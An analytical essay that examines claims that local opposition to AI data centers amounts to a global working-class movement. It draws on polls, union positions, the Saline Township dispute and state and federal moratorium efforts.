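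Protesters against data centers share more grievances than demands. People in Chile, Mexico and Uruguay worry about water, while Irish and Dutch campaigners talk more about electricity. Secrecy angers people almost everywhere. Near London, residents of North Ockenden complained that 30 days was too short to study more than 2,700 pages about a proposed 600-megawatt data center, according to Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty data centres*. But Johor's residents asked for compensation, those in Naas want construction to stop nationwide, and hundreds of people who marched to AI companies' offices in central London wanted citizens' assemblies on AI.

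A moratorium is the closest thing to a common demand. Greenpeace wants one in Australia, and many American campaigners want one in the United States. But each group is asking its own government, and a pause in one country could push projects into the other.

A few organizations work across borders. Beyond Fossil Fuels, which paid for Fearon's study with Friends of the Earth Ireland, campaigns across Europe, and the international legal group ClientEarth joined the Irish lawsuit. The Climate Emergency Fund, which funds activists, has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups working on data centers and AI, and has received requests from four continents. These are mostly professional environmental organizations, while the residents who oppose data centers have usually organized only in their own town or region.

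There is much less evidence of coordinated action across countries. The largest joint protest since Robinson's essay appeared was held on 18 July, entirely within the United States. The conservative group that called it is unlikely to describe itself as part of a global working class.

Accounts differ on how much local campaigns help one another. Otero Verzier says that campaigners in Marseille, Amsterdam, Madrid and Santiago share information and learn from one another's victories. She has firsthand knowledge, since she worked with residents in Quilicura and persuaded the AI researcher Kate Crawford to travel to Chile and help them. An article in Waging Nonviolence argues that campaigns often lack the "connective tissue" that would save them from starting from scratch each time. The article also asks foundations to give the campaigns more money, so its author has a reason to stress what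 they lack. Both accounts could be accurate if a few experts and experienced activists know each other well but most local groups do not.

Robinson offers the AI Resist List as further evidence of a global movement. Activists, journalists and researchers launched this public database in May 2026 to document resistance to AI around the world. It could help a group in Naas find one in Santiago that has fought the same company. But it can also list protests by groups that don't know about each other. The list would be better evidence if it recorded which campaigns had shared lawyers, money or plans.

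Robinson says only that a global movement is coming into being. The evidence supports this, but the claim would be doubtful without the Irish lawsuit and the European contacts that Otero Verzier describes.

### Whether blocked projects move to poorer countries

If a company responds to a protest by building elsewhere, another community has to deal with the data center. In the New Republic article *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, Barnes (2026) argues that technology companies may look to Latin America as American voters of both parties turn against data centers. This is a serious difficulty for Robinson's account, because residents of Virginia and Brazil would then have opposing interests in where the company builds.

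Otero Verzier thinks data center companies treat the world as "a board game" and plan projects in several places at once. She estimates that servers and chips make up 60 percent of a data center's cost, power generation 25 percent, and land and buildings 15 percent. A company that left a $1 billion project would write off about $150 million of land and buildings and could take much of the rest with it. Planning in parallel also means that opponents can win some fights without reducing what a company builds. If it needs three sites and applies for five, they can block two and it can still build three.

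Distance is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Light takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometers through a cable and back. That delay matters in stock trading, but a chatbot's user would barely notice it, and it makes almost no difference to training a model. Data protection laws, unreliable grids and American controls on chip exports are probably more important reasons to keep data centers where they are.

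Few projects seem to have left the United States for Latin America so far. Brazil had 706 megawatts of data center capacity in August 2026, about half of the region's total, according to S&P Global's *Brazil leads Latin America in data center growth on renewable energy* (2026). The whole region therefore had roughly 1.4 gigawatts, slightly less than the first phase of Utah's Stratos Project. Brazil added a record 106 megawatts in eight months, but S&P Global attributes its lead to renewable energy and local demand for data. Fortaleza, which is trying to attract data processing from overseas, fits Barnes's expectation better.

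There is stronger evidence that companies move within a country. Oxford Economics' *Tech companies shift metro strategy for new data centers* finds that the largest technology companies are choosing more remote American locations to avoid opposition in big cities. The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026) reports that the American company behind the Mayo project picked that county because grid capacity was short around Dublin. The company then met opposition in Mayo too.

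The clearest case of data center development moving across a border involves one of Robinson's own examples. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they were using too much of its land and electricity, and it kept strict limits when it reopened applications in 2022. Developers built across the strait in Johor, which is much poorer and is now one of the largest data center hubs in Southeast Asia. Singapore's limits had helped to create the boom that led Johor residents to protest about dust and noise.

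Chilean officials feared that their national plan would drive data centers to Argentina or Querétaro, but Otero Verzier says the companies stayed because they valued Chile's stability. Rules on where and how companies can build may therefore drive away fewer data centers than a complete ban would.

Moving a data center can do more harm than building it at the original site if people at the new site are less free to object. Ramachandran and Sabhikhi (2026), in *No Data Centers in Anyone's Backyard*, describe Google's planned $15 billion AI hub in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Its backers promised 188,000 jobs, but journalists and residents who checked the claim arrived at 1,225. The authorities refused to release the agreement with the companies, and Instagram, at the request of law enforcement, blocked users in India from seeing an investigation of the land purchases. In the Brazilian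 state of Ceará, seven members of the Anacé Indigenous group are in a protection program after receiving death threats over their opposition to a TikTok data center.

Ramachandran and Sabhikhi do not identify a project that a company moved abroad after losing a fight in the United States. Google may have wanted a data center in India anyway to serve its many users there. Governments also invite these projects. Trinidad and Tobago, a nation of 1.5 million, signed agreements with American technology companies in July 2026, and officials expect over 5,000 jobs, according to GZERO Media (2026). Some Trinidadians doubt that the country can spare the electricity and water, but others would see a protest against the project as a threat to their job prospects.

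### The limits of protest against nearby harm

Tsui and Martin (2026), in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance*, consider an extreme case of relocation, in which data centers move into orbit. Elon Musk's SpaceX and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin are working on solar-powered data centers in orbit, and Google has a similar project. Tsui and Martin doubt that the plans are practical, but ask what would happen to the opposition if the plans succeeded. No one would live next to the servers, so complaints about noise, wells and household bills would lose much of their force. The companies could still use the computers for surveillance or weapons, and would have even less need for the consent of people on the ground.

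Tsui and Martin's argument applies equally to a data center on another continent. A Virginia resident who objects only to a data center's hum has no reason to care about one in Trinidad. They conclude that opponents need "a wider and deeper movement" that also questions what data centers are for and who controls them. They see such a movement beginning in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, where people oppose a data center partly because it would serve nuclear research at Los Alamos.

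This creates a practical problem for organizers, because many people get involved because of nearby harm. In a randomized trial with 3,467 participants, the research group Social Change Lab tested 11 arguments against AI and found that environmental effects were the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower, and human extinction ranked last. People who say in a survey that they are willing to act may not do so, but a campaign that talks less about water and more about the power of AI's owners, as Robinson would like, could lose some supporters.

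Residents might also reject the idea that their protest is too limited. Campaigners in Uruguay went to court in 2022 to find out how much water a planned Google data center would use, and learned that it was 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google eventually reduced the project and agreed not to cool it with water. That gave the people who feared for their water supply what they needed, but Google still got a data center, so the campaign did little to weaken the class that Robinson holds responsible.

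### Movement as a reason to work together

Ramachandran and Sabhikhi argue instead that the danger of displacement gives communities a reason to join forces, since companies can play them off against each other. They want American campaigners to ask, before celebrating the defeat of a project, whether it is likely to reappear abroad and, if so, to keep opposing it there.

Suppose a company would spend up to $30 million to protect its neighbors from noise and pollution. One town demands $20 million of protection and another accepts $5 million, so the company builds in the second. If both towns insist on $20 million, the company has to pay it wherever it builds. But each town can still gain by quietly offering a discount, especially if it is poor and needs the tax revenue. An agreement between them would need a lot of trust, or a law that applies to both.

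Trade unions have long faced the same problem when employers move factories to low-wage countries. Robinson's theory predicts it, since he thinks only people who organize internationally can restrain capital that moves between countries. This gives activists in different countries a reason to unite, but it doesn't show that they have. Ramachandran and Sabhikhi write that American activists should build relationships with their foreign counterparts, and warn that these may be "awkward and stilted" at first. They would hardly need to give that advice if the movement Robinson describes already had strong ties between countries.

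The Filipino sociologist Bello (2026), in *AI Provokes Popular Rebellion*, goes further than Robinson and describes a "worldwide grassroots rebellion" against the loss of jobs and local water. The protests have spread far enough to be called worldwide, but the two grievances often belong to different people. An office worker in Dublin who fears for her job may want AI restricted whether or not her city has data centers, while a farmer in Querétaro may need only a reliable water supply.

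Bello shares much of Robinson's Marxism but gives governments a larger role. He argues that states pursue AI for their own security, whether their economies resemble America's or China's, and that this drive is partly independent of profit. This drive matters especially for facial recognition and autonomous weapons. If he is right, campaigners face governments as well as companies. A company may abandon a site when protests make it too expensive, but a government that wants a data center for its army has little reason to build it abroad and can use the police to keep the site open.

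## Whether the protests are working-class struggle

Robinson's central conclusion is that resistance to data centers is working-class struggle. This could be true of a campaign in a single town, so it doesn't depend on a global movement. But he doesn't explain what makes a campaign working-class struggle. He could mean that the protesters are workers, that their opponent is capital, or that they see themselves as acting for their class.

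A protest can fit one of these meanings and not another. If the bakers campaign against a public road through the park, they are workers, but they aren't fighting capital. A landlord who sues the bakery over its smoke is fighting capital, but he isn't a worker, so Robinson needs to show more than that the protesters oppose a corporation. He doesn't need to show that they think of themselves as a class, because bakers who strike for a raise are waging class struggle even if each of them is thinking only about the rent.

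### Who opposes data centers

Robinson writes that seven in ten people in the United States oppose data centers in their communities. This matches Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, which reports that 71 percent of Americans opposed a local AI data center in March 2026 and 27 percent favored one. Only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

Opposition has grown since then. The energy news site Heatmap's research service found 42 percent of registered voters opposed to a nearby data center in August 2025, 51 percent in February 2026 and 75 percent in August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a smaller rise, from 49 percent in a survey that ended in March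 to 61 percent in one that ended in July.

Much of the difference between Gallup and Annenberg comes from people who don't take a side. In Annenberg's later survey, a quarter of respondents neither supported nor opposed a data center, while almost everyone in Gallup's chose one or the other. In Annenberg's spring survey, 49 percent were against and 21 percent in favor, so opponents made up 70 percent of those who took a side, close to Gallup's 72 percent. By July, Annenberg's figure was 81 percent. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports less opposition, with 46 percent against and 26 percent in favor, or 64 percent of those who took a side.

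Majorities of Democrats (69 percent), Republicans (54 percent) and independents (53 percent) opposed local data centers in Annenberg's July results. Democrats tend to feel more strongly, with 56 percent strongly opposed in Gallup's poll, compared with 39 percent of Republicans. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports a similar gap in a Politico poll about data centers within three miles of home, which 53 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33 percent of Donald Trump's opposed.

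Gallup found that opposition ranged from 63 percent in the West to 76 percent in the Midwest, but did not differ meaningfully by income, education, race or age, or between cities and the countryside. These breakdowns are more relevant to Robinson's argument than the overall figure, but they give it less support.

Workers in the Marxist sense make up most of almost any large group of Americans. Suppose that 85 of every 100 adults depend on wages and the other 15 live off a business or other property. If 71 percent of each group oppose data centers, the opponents include about 60 workers and 11 owners. Workers are then 85 percent of the opponents, but also 85 percent of the supporters. Opposition would be a better sign of class conflict if workers were more likely than owners to share it.

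Income is only a rough guide to class in this sense, as the well-paid pilot and the struggling shopkeeper show. Pollsters could measure it more accurately by asking people whether they work for someone else, work for themselves or employ others.

Poll respondents are also not the same people as protesters. Speaking at a zoning hearing takes a free evening and some confidence with officials, so it is probably easier for retirees and professionals than for someone on a night shift. Bove reported that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center, so most of them are not describing a harm they have experienced. California Sun's *Emily Hoeven on the inversion of AI’s discontent* (2026) reports that Hoeven, a San Francisco Chronicle columnist, found more dread in the Bay Area than in towns that host data centers, such as Ellendale, North Dakota. She had expected the most anger in the host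 towns. That is one columnist's impression, but it is a reason not to treat the polls as a measure of resistance in the places that data centers affect directly.

### What the opponents object to

Private companies own nearly all the large data centers, so almost every protest opposes capital. Robinson's conclusion that the protests are class struggle is easiest to defend if opposing capital is enough. But by that standard, a rival company that opposes a data center because it wants the site for a warehouse would also be engaged in class struggle.

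Robinson could ask for a closer connection, in which people object to what the owners of AI do as owners. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. About a fifth worried about local quality of life, and a similar share about economic costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI. Few people seem to have a single reason. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, a large majority of both supporters and opponents had weighed five or more factors.

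The Annenberg surveys suggest that the new opponents didn't change their minds about AI itself. While opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed about the same, at 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer. People who used AI heavily were almost as likely to oppose a local data center as people who never used it. If a growing revolt against AI's owners explained the increase, views of AI would probably have worsened too. But the surveys didn't measure opinions of the owners, and people can enjoy using AI while resenting its owners.

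### Homeowners and farmers

*Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), an article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, describes the protests as "working-class communities" rising up against big technology companies. One of its examples is a crowd of suburban homeowners in Festus, Missouri, shouting down politicians who supported a data center. In a similar case, the local board in Howell Township, a farming area in Michigan, voted against rezoning land for a data center. Both places are in counties that voted heavily for Trump in 2024.

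A person can have a mortgage, vote Republican and still be working class. A nurse who owns a house in Festus still sells her labor to live, and the house she lives in is not capital. But owning it gives her an interest that other workers may not share. If a data center cut nearby home values by 5 percent, she would lose $15,000 on a $300,000 house, while the tenant next door would lose nothing and might eventually pay less rent. She is acting as a property owner if she is fighting to save the $15,000, but she and the tenant share the same interest if she is worried about her electricity bill.

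Farmers who own their land and do most of the work themselves are harder to count as working class. Marx and Engels put peasants, shopkeepers and artisans in the lower middle class. They wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* that such people fight the bourgeoisie to save themselves from extinction, and called them conservative for that reason. This fairly describes a Michigan farmer who wants the township to stay as it is.

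Robinson can include a farmer among the "popular classes", since that term covers peasants. He would then have to call the protests a popular struggle against capital, which is easier to defend than his claim that they are working-class struggle. Belonging to the popular classes still doesn't determine which side a farmer will take, because some farmers want to sell their land.

### Saline Township

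A dispute in Saline Township, a community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan, involved farmers, a developer and union members. On 10 September 2025 the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data center. The residents who packed the hall overwhelmingly opposed the rezoning and talked about noise, their wells and possible electricity shortages, according to The Saline Post's *Related Digital, Landowners Sue Saline Township for Rezoning Denial*.

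Two days later the developer, Related Digital, sued the township. The owners of the farmland joined the lawsuit, so rural property owners were on both sides.

They accused the township of exclusionary zoning. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* explains that laws against this practice originally aimed to stop wealthy areas from keeping out poor people and minorities. In Michigan they also prevent a local government from completely banning a lawful land use when there is a demonstrated need for it. Saline Township had an industrial zoning category but no land assigned to it.

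The township's lawyers warned that the landowners could claim damages, and mentioned a $50 million judgment against a community in northern Michigan, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The board then voted 4–1 to settle and let the project go ahead, with only James Marion, the township supervisor, voting no. A judge later refused to let a nearby landowner intervene in the case (Planet Detroit).

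Under the settlement, Related Digital agreed to pay $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects. It also promised at least $1.6 million a year to the township and $8 million a year to local schools, along with a 55-decibel noise limit and a cooling system that doesn't use water. Bridge Michigan reports that the project's cost has since reached $56 billion, so the $14 million is about 0.025 percent of the total. Tim Bruneau, a resident who thought the township should have demanded much more, called the payments "probably a joke for them".

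Oracle, which will run the data center for OpenAI, later asked for a 12-year, 50 percent cut in property taxes, based on a valuation of $43 billion. In July 2026, the township approved a much smaller tax break, based on $4.8 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026).

This case is some of the best American evidence for Robinson's view of the state. An elected township board, backed by most residents, rejected the project, and within weeks a lawsuit led it to give way. The law also protected the local families who owned the fields, but they could hardly have put so much pressure on the township without a wealthy developer.

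Union members are now building the data center. In June, Oracle counted more than 700 of them on the site, working under a project labor agreement with 14 skilled trade unions. Such an agreement sets pay and conditions for a project in advance, usually in exchange for the unions' promise not to strike. The data center is also the first covered by a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), the umbrella group for construction unions. NABTU's president, Sean McGarvey, was listed as a speaker at the groundbreaking ceremony, along with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an executive from the investment firm Blackstone (The Sun Times News (2026)).

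The residents clearly confronted capital, but the most organized workers involved had made an agreement with it. They had good reason to, since they would have lost a large, well-paid project if the residents had won.

There is less sign that the residents saw themselves as acting for a class. Marion said, "We're a farming rural township, and that's what we want to stay". That is loyalty to a place, which a farm laborer and his employer can share. Bruneau came closer to Robinson's language at a meeting about the tax break, when he complained that "billionaires and greedy politicians" would always want more. But his complaint sets ordinary people against a rich and powerful few, and a local builder with 20 employees or a politician of either party could agree with it. John James, the Republican candidate for governor, spoke outside the site in October, according to *Governor's race hits Saline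 Township, site of massive data center project* (Jackson, 2026).

Officials sometimes divide people by class more sharply than residents do. The mayor of Shelbyville, Indiana, was caught on tape dismissing opponents of a data center as poor people in bad houses, according to an essay reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026). Such contempt can give people a new sense of shared class.

### Why the building trades support data centers

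Robinson doesn't mention unions, the largest organizations of workers in the dispute. Construction unions have become some of the industry's most effective allies.

Data centers accounted for only about 2.3 percent of US construction spending in April 2026, but some local unions rely on them heavily. Union officials quoted by Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, say they provide at least half the working hours for an electricians' local in the Washington area and at least 40 percent for the building trades in central Ohio. Power plants for data centers create more work. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was putting together a class of over 200. A pause in data center construction could leave many of these people unemployed, even if it hardly affected construction as a whole.

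In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on new data centers. Unions also opposed a statewide moratorium in Maine, stricter standards in Illinois and an end to Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers. In Colorado, the sponsor of a bill to regulate data centers added tax incentives to win labor's support, but unions still opposed it and Democrats shelved it, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

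The two sides sometimes meet in person. At a council meeting in Joliet, Illinois, union members sat in the front row with signs that read "vote yes for union jobs". A resident named Alicia Morales complained that the union members had bullied people on the way in. If both she and they work for wages, the argument was partly between workers.

Mark McManus, the president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, answers critics by saying the data centers "would still be getting built" if his union refused to work on them. He has a point, since only about a third of commercial construction is unionized. But he also says his members work on over 90 percent of US data center projects. Companies in a hurry would struggle to replace that many skilled pipefitters, so the union probably has more bargaining power than he suggests.

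### The unions on the other side

National Nurses United has endorsed the bill for a national moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March. Its co-president Jamie Brown says hospital executives use AI to justify unsafe staffing and to replace nurses' judgment. The American Association of University Professors has endorsed the bill too (AAUP).

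Other unions are more hesitant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, wants a slowdown, but her union has not formally endorsed the bill. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, appeared with Sanders when he called for a moratorium but says her union doesn't support one. The professors' association is affiliated with her union, so unions can disagree even within a single branch of the labor movement.

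Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes the split as between blue-collar and white-collar workers. That is roughly right, but how AI affects each group's jobs seems to matter more than the kind of work they do. Electricians get work from data centers now, and few expect AI to replace them. Nurses and flight attendants get none of the construction work, and fear that their employers will use AI to monitor or replace them. SMART, which represents both sheet metal and rail workers, has members with each kind of interest. SMART (2026) welcomes its members' work building data centers but objects to AI that companies use for surveillance and to data centers built with poorly paid labor.

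The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, tried to satisfy everyone at its June convention. Delegates spent much of it discussing their anxiety about AI, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). They adopted a resolution, which appears in AFL-CIO's *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026). The federation will demand that union labor build, operate and maintain data centers, and it wants their owners to pay a fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs. The resolution doesn't call for a pause, and Nelson thought it fell short.

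The delegates justified their position by citing "solidarity with each other and the working class", and they also promised in the resolution to stop "Big Tech billionaires" from using AI against workers. Few documents in the American dispute use the language of class so openly. This is awkward for Robinson, because these workers are acting in the name of their class and have decided that its members should build data centers on better terms.

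AFSCME, a union for state and local government workers, went further in August. Its resolution, *Data Centers* (2026), says that governments should not subsidize data centers and that the union's affiliates should consider supporting state and local moratoriums. It mentions higher electricity costs, noise and pressure on water supplies, as a residents' group might. It also includes prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships for construction workers, which the building trades could support.

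### Stephen Lerner's appeal to the unions

Stephen Lerner, who helped lead the Justice for Janitors campaign of the 1980s and 1990s, wants unions to join the opposition. In an essay republished by Portside as *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he argues that unions grow when they are part of something larger. He thinks they risk opposing one of the broadest popular movements in recent history for the sake of a temporary boom.

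Lerner blames large projects with special labor agreements for part of the decline of construction unions. Unions represented 80 percent of construction workers at the end of the Second World War and represent 11 percent now. The industry has added almost 7 million jobs over that time, while union membership has stayed at around 1 million. He argues that the best-paid jobs on large projects attract the limited number of union members, and non-union contractors take over the ordinary building work. When the large project ends, the union has fewer employers to return to. Lerner says this happened in Washington when union members built the Metro system in the 1970s and 1980s.

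Suppose a local union has 1,000 members, all working on schools and offices. A data center hires 600 of them at higher pay for three years, and non-union firms win the contracts they would have worked on. When the data center is finished, the 600 return to a market where the union has lost more than half its work. The union can avoid this by training 600 new members for the schools and offices, and NABTU reported a record number of apprentices in 2025. But the new members will also need work after the boom.

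Lerner can't attribute most of the fall from 80 to 11 percent to large projects, because union membership also collapsed in many industries without them. His warning about the end of the boom is more convincing. It gives construction unions a reason to use their current bargaining power for lasting gains, such as union contracts on the companies' other buildings, but it gives an unemployed electrician little reason to turn down three years of good pay.

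### Doubts from other Marxists

Sublation Magazine's *The Data Center Revolution* (2026) rejects conclusions like Robinson's on Marxist grounds. It argues that a class is a political organization, not just a category of wage earners. A century ago, workers responded to new machinery with strikes, cooperatives and parties of their own. Without such organization, workers' problems become grievances that the existing parties compete to exploit. The essay also describes local resistance to data centers as a fight over whether local labor will count in AI production. That description fits the construction unions better than it fits residents who want no data center at all.

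Events since April partly support the prediction about the parties. Lerner credits the revolt against data centers with a key role in the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections. In June, the writer and organizer Astra Taylor argued that the opposition was a huge opportunity for the party, according to The New Republic's *How Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy*. Both welcome the Democrats benefiting from the revolt, but a Marxist who wants an independent workers' party would see it as the usual way for a protest to end.

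But if only people in a class-conscious organization can wage class struggle, as the magazine holds, most strikes in American history don't count. Robinson can reasonably use the term more loosely, as most Marxists do.

In Black Agenda Report's *The Commodification of Social Justice* (2026), Anthony Rogers-Wright accepts that Americans overwhelmingly oppose data centers and that rising electricity bills hurt poor and working-class people. But he argues that "elitist and compromised" environmental groups should not lead the fight. Professional campaigners can bring lawyers and money that a town lacks, as they have in Ireland, but they also answer to donors, who may care more about carbon emissions than about unaffordable electricity bills. A campaign can therefore have mostly working-class supporters while other people choose its demands. This weakens Robinson's description of the resistance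 as coming "from below", though it doesn't refute his account.

### Conflict as the origin of class

Robinson's best reply is that he doesn't need to find a united working class at the start. The historian E. P. Thompson argued in a 1978 essay that people come into conflict over particular issues and discover their common interests along the way, rather than forming a class before they begin to struggle. He had earlier studied 18th-century English crowds that forced dealers to sell grain at a price the crowds considered fair. They were fighting over the cost of living rather than wages, much like people who protest against their electricity bills today.

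A writer on ZNetwork, a left-wing site, makes a practical version of this argument by saying that the fight against data centers lets organizers train leaders, practice making decisions democratically and build broad coalitions. The Real News Network published a proposal to link the wider fight against AI to union organizing at the points where workers could stop the supply of data centers. That would bring the struggle Robinson describes back to the workplace, where workers have the most power.

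Thompson's argument makes Robinson's claim more plausible but harder to check. Many local conflicts never produce any sense of class, and observers often can't tell which ones did until years later. For now, Thompson's argument supports the claim that the protests could become working-class struggle, not the stronger claim that they already are.

Robinson could also answer that workers are ratepayers and residents as well as employees. Their standard of living depends on both their pay and what it will buy. The increase of $197 a year in the Texas model would cost a full-time worker about 10 cents per hour worked. A union would resist a pay cut of that size, so a fight over an equal increase in bills seems to have something to do with class too. This is a good reason to count many of the protests about bills as working-class struggle, whatever the protesters call themselves.

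But the same calculation shows why the building trades are unlikely to join a campaign to stop construction. An electrician who gets 500 extra hours of work at $50 an hour earns $25,000, more than 100 times what she loses on her bill. She and her neighbors could more easily agree to demand that data centers pay their full costs and hire union labor. The AFL-CIO and AFSCME resolutions both include versions of this demand. An alliance on those terms would get workers and residents more from the companies, but they would have to accept construction.

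Boston Review held a panel on 17 August 2026 about whether organizing against data centers could lead to lasting coalitions, with Taylor, the journalist Robinson Meyer and Nicholas Rabb as speakers (Boston Review, *Powering Politics*, 2026). In Saline Township, the interests of construction workers and nearby residents may converge. The developers expect to finish the data center at the end of 2027. Most of the workers will then need other jobs, and the residents will still have electricity bills to pay.

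## Moratoriums, public ownership and the role of the state

Residents and unions would need a government to enforce any deal in which data centers pay their full costs and hire union labor. Robinson ends his essay by discussing the role of the state and two proposals from Senator Bernie Sanders: a national moratorium on data centers and a 50 percent public stake in AI companies. He doesn't clearly endorse either, and warns that public ownership can help the owners of capital as easily as restrain them.

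### The national moratorium bill

Robinson writes that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill in March. They announced it together on 25 March, but only Sanders introduced it then. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version with nine cosponsors on 24 June, the day after Robinson's essay came out, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

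Sanders called the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) a "reasonable pause" to AI development, and Robinson repeats the phrase. The bill would ban building new data centers and upgrading old ones, but it would not directly stop AI development, because companies could keep training and selling models in the data centers they already have. The ban would also apply to work already under way, so developers would have to stop work on half-finished buildings until it ended.

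The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either cools its hardware with liquid or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. A 30-megawatt data center that handles bank payments on liquid-cooled servers would therefore count as an AI data center. The bank could still build a data center of that size with older, air-cooled racks that use 10 kilowatts each.

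The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that explicitly ended it and met a long list of conditions. Federal officials would need to approve AI products before companies released them. The laws would have to make companies share their wealth with the public and include policies to prevent AI from displacing workers. New data centers could not raise household bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. Nearby communities could reject them, and the jobs the centers created would have to be union jobs with strong labor standards.

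Congress could easily meet some of these conditions, such as the ban on subsidies, but the climate condition is much harder. A data center that burns gas emits carbon dioxide, and one that buys solar power from the grid may leave other customers using gas. If Congress took the condition literally, it could approve very few data centers. But the conditions work more as a political program than as a legal barrier, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

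The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would initially cover most of the world. It would make it harder for companies to respond by building abroad, and it would give the United States a great deal of power over other countries' AI industries. Robinson objects when American trade negotiators press other countries to weaken their AI laws, and the bill would use similar pressure to strengthen them.

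The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Maine, New York and Texas

States have moved faster than Congress. In April, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium, which would have paused construction until November 2027, according to MultiState. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because it would have blocked a planned data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

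New York became the first state to impose a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on 14 July. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but it has no fixed deadline and will continue until state officials finish an environmental study, according to the law firm Foley's summary, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

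The order doesn't affect local permits or projects whose state applications were already complete. It also exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine, education or research (MeriTalk SLG, *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*). The state legislature had passed a stricter bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts, but Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto it in favor of her own order.

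Texas is a more important case because it has at least 335 operating data centers, more than any state except Virginia. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican seeking reelection, told regulators to audit all the data centers waiting to connect to the state's main grid and to stop approving them in the meantime. The queue had more than 1,800 projects requesting a total of over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, according to Texas Tribune (2026). About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers. The order did not stop developers from generating their own power on site, and it did not apply to El Paso, which is outside the main grid and has several large projects.

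Abbott closed part of that gap on 21 September by telling the state's environmental agency not to issue permits to data centers. In October, two advocacy groups found that some permits had still gone through the agency's automated system, and the agency suspended 17 approvals.

On 3 November, Abbott lost to Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had said for months that Abbott would end the pause after the election. Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that ten days later his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished collecting information, and that permits soon resumed. One of the first went to a 750-megawatt gas plant for a SpaceX data center. The grid operator had not yet published its findings, which it planned to release on 10 December.

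The Texas permit freeze lasted less than eight weeks. New York's may last a year, but the largest data centers had not been going there. Two states are too few to establish a pattern, but Robinson's idea of structural power would predict this difference, since a government can most easily refuse investment it wasn't going to get. Counties are even less able to refuse. Hill County, Texas, approved a moratorium in May and withdrew it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million.

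Elections, by contrast, push politicians away from the industry. In 2015 Abbott signed the law that exempts large data centers from sales tax for up to 20 years, but by June 2026 he was campaigning against the exemption. Voters evidently had some power over one of the industry's allies, at least before the election.

Hinojosa wants a new moratorium that would last until the legislature passes permanent rules. Like the Sanders bill, her rules would end subsidies, protect household bills, require union labor and give communities a say. She would also ban the nondisclosure agreements that keep residents from learning about projects. The legislature meets on 12 January, but most laws it passes would not take effect until September 2027. Since winning, she has told businesses that she doesn't hate data centers, only how they take advantage of Texas. She could therefore end up using the moratorium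 to get better terms, and the building trades might accept that more easily than a long ban.

### What voters decided in local referendums

In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first referendum against data centers, and voters backed limits on future projects by about two to one, according to Katzenberger (2026) in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that Monterey Park, California, voted 86 to 14 percent in June for a complete ban, which applied to at least one project that was almost ready to build.

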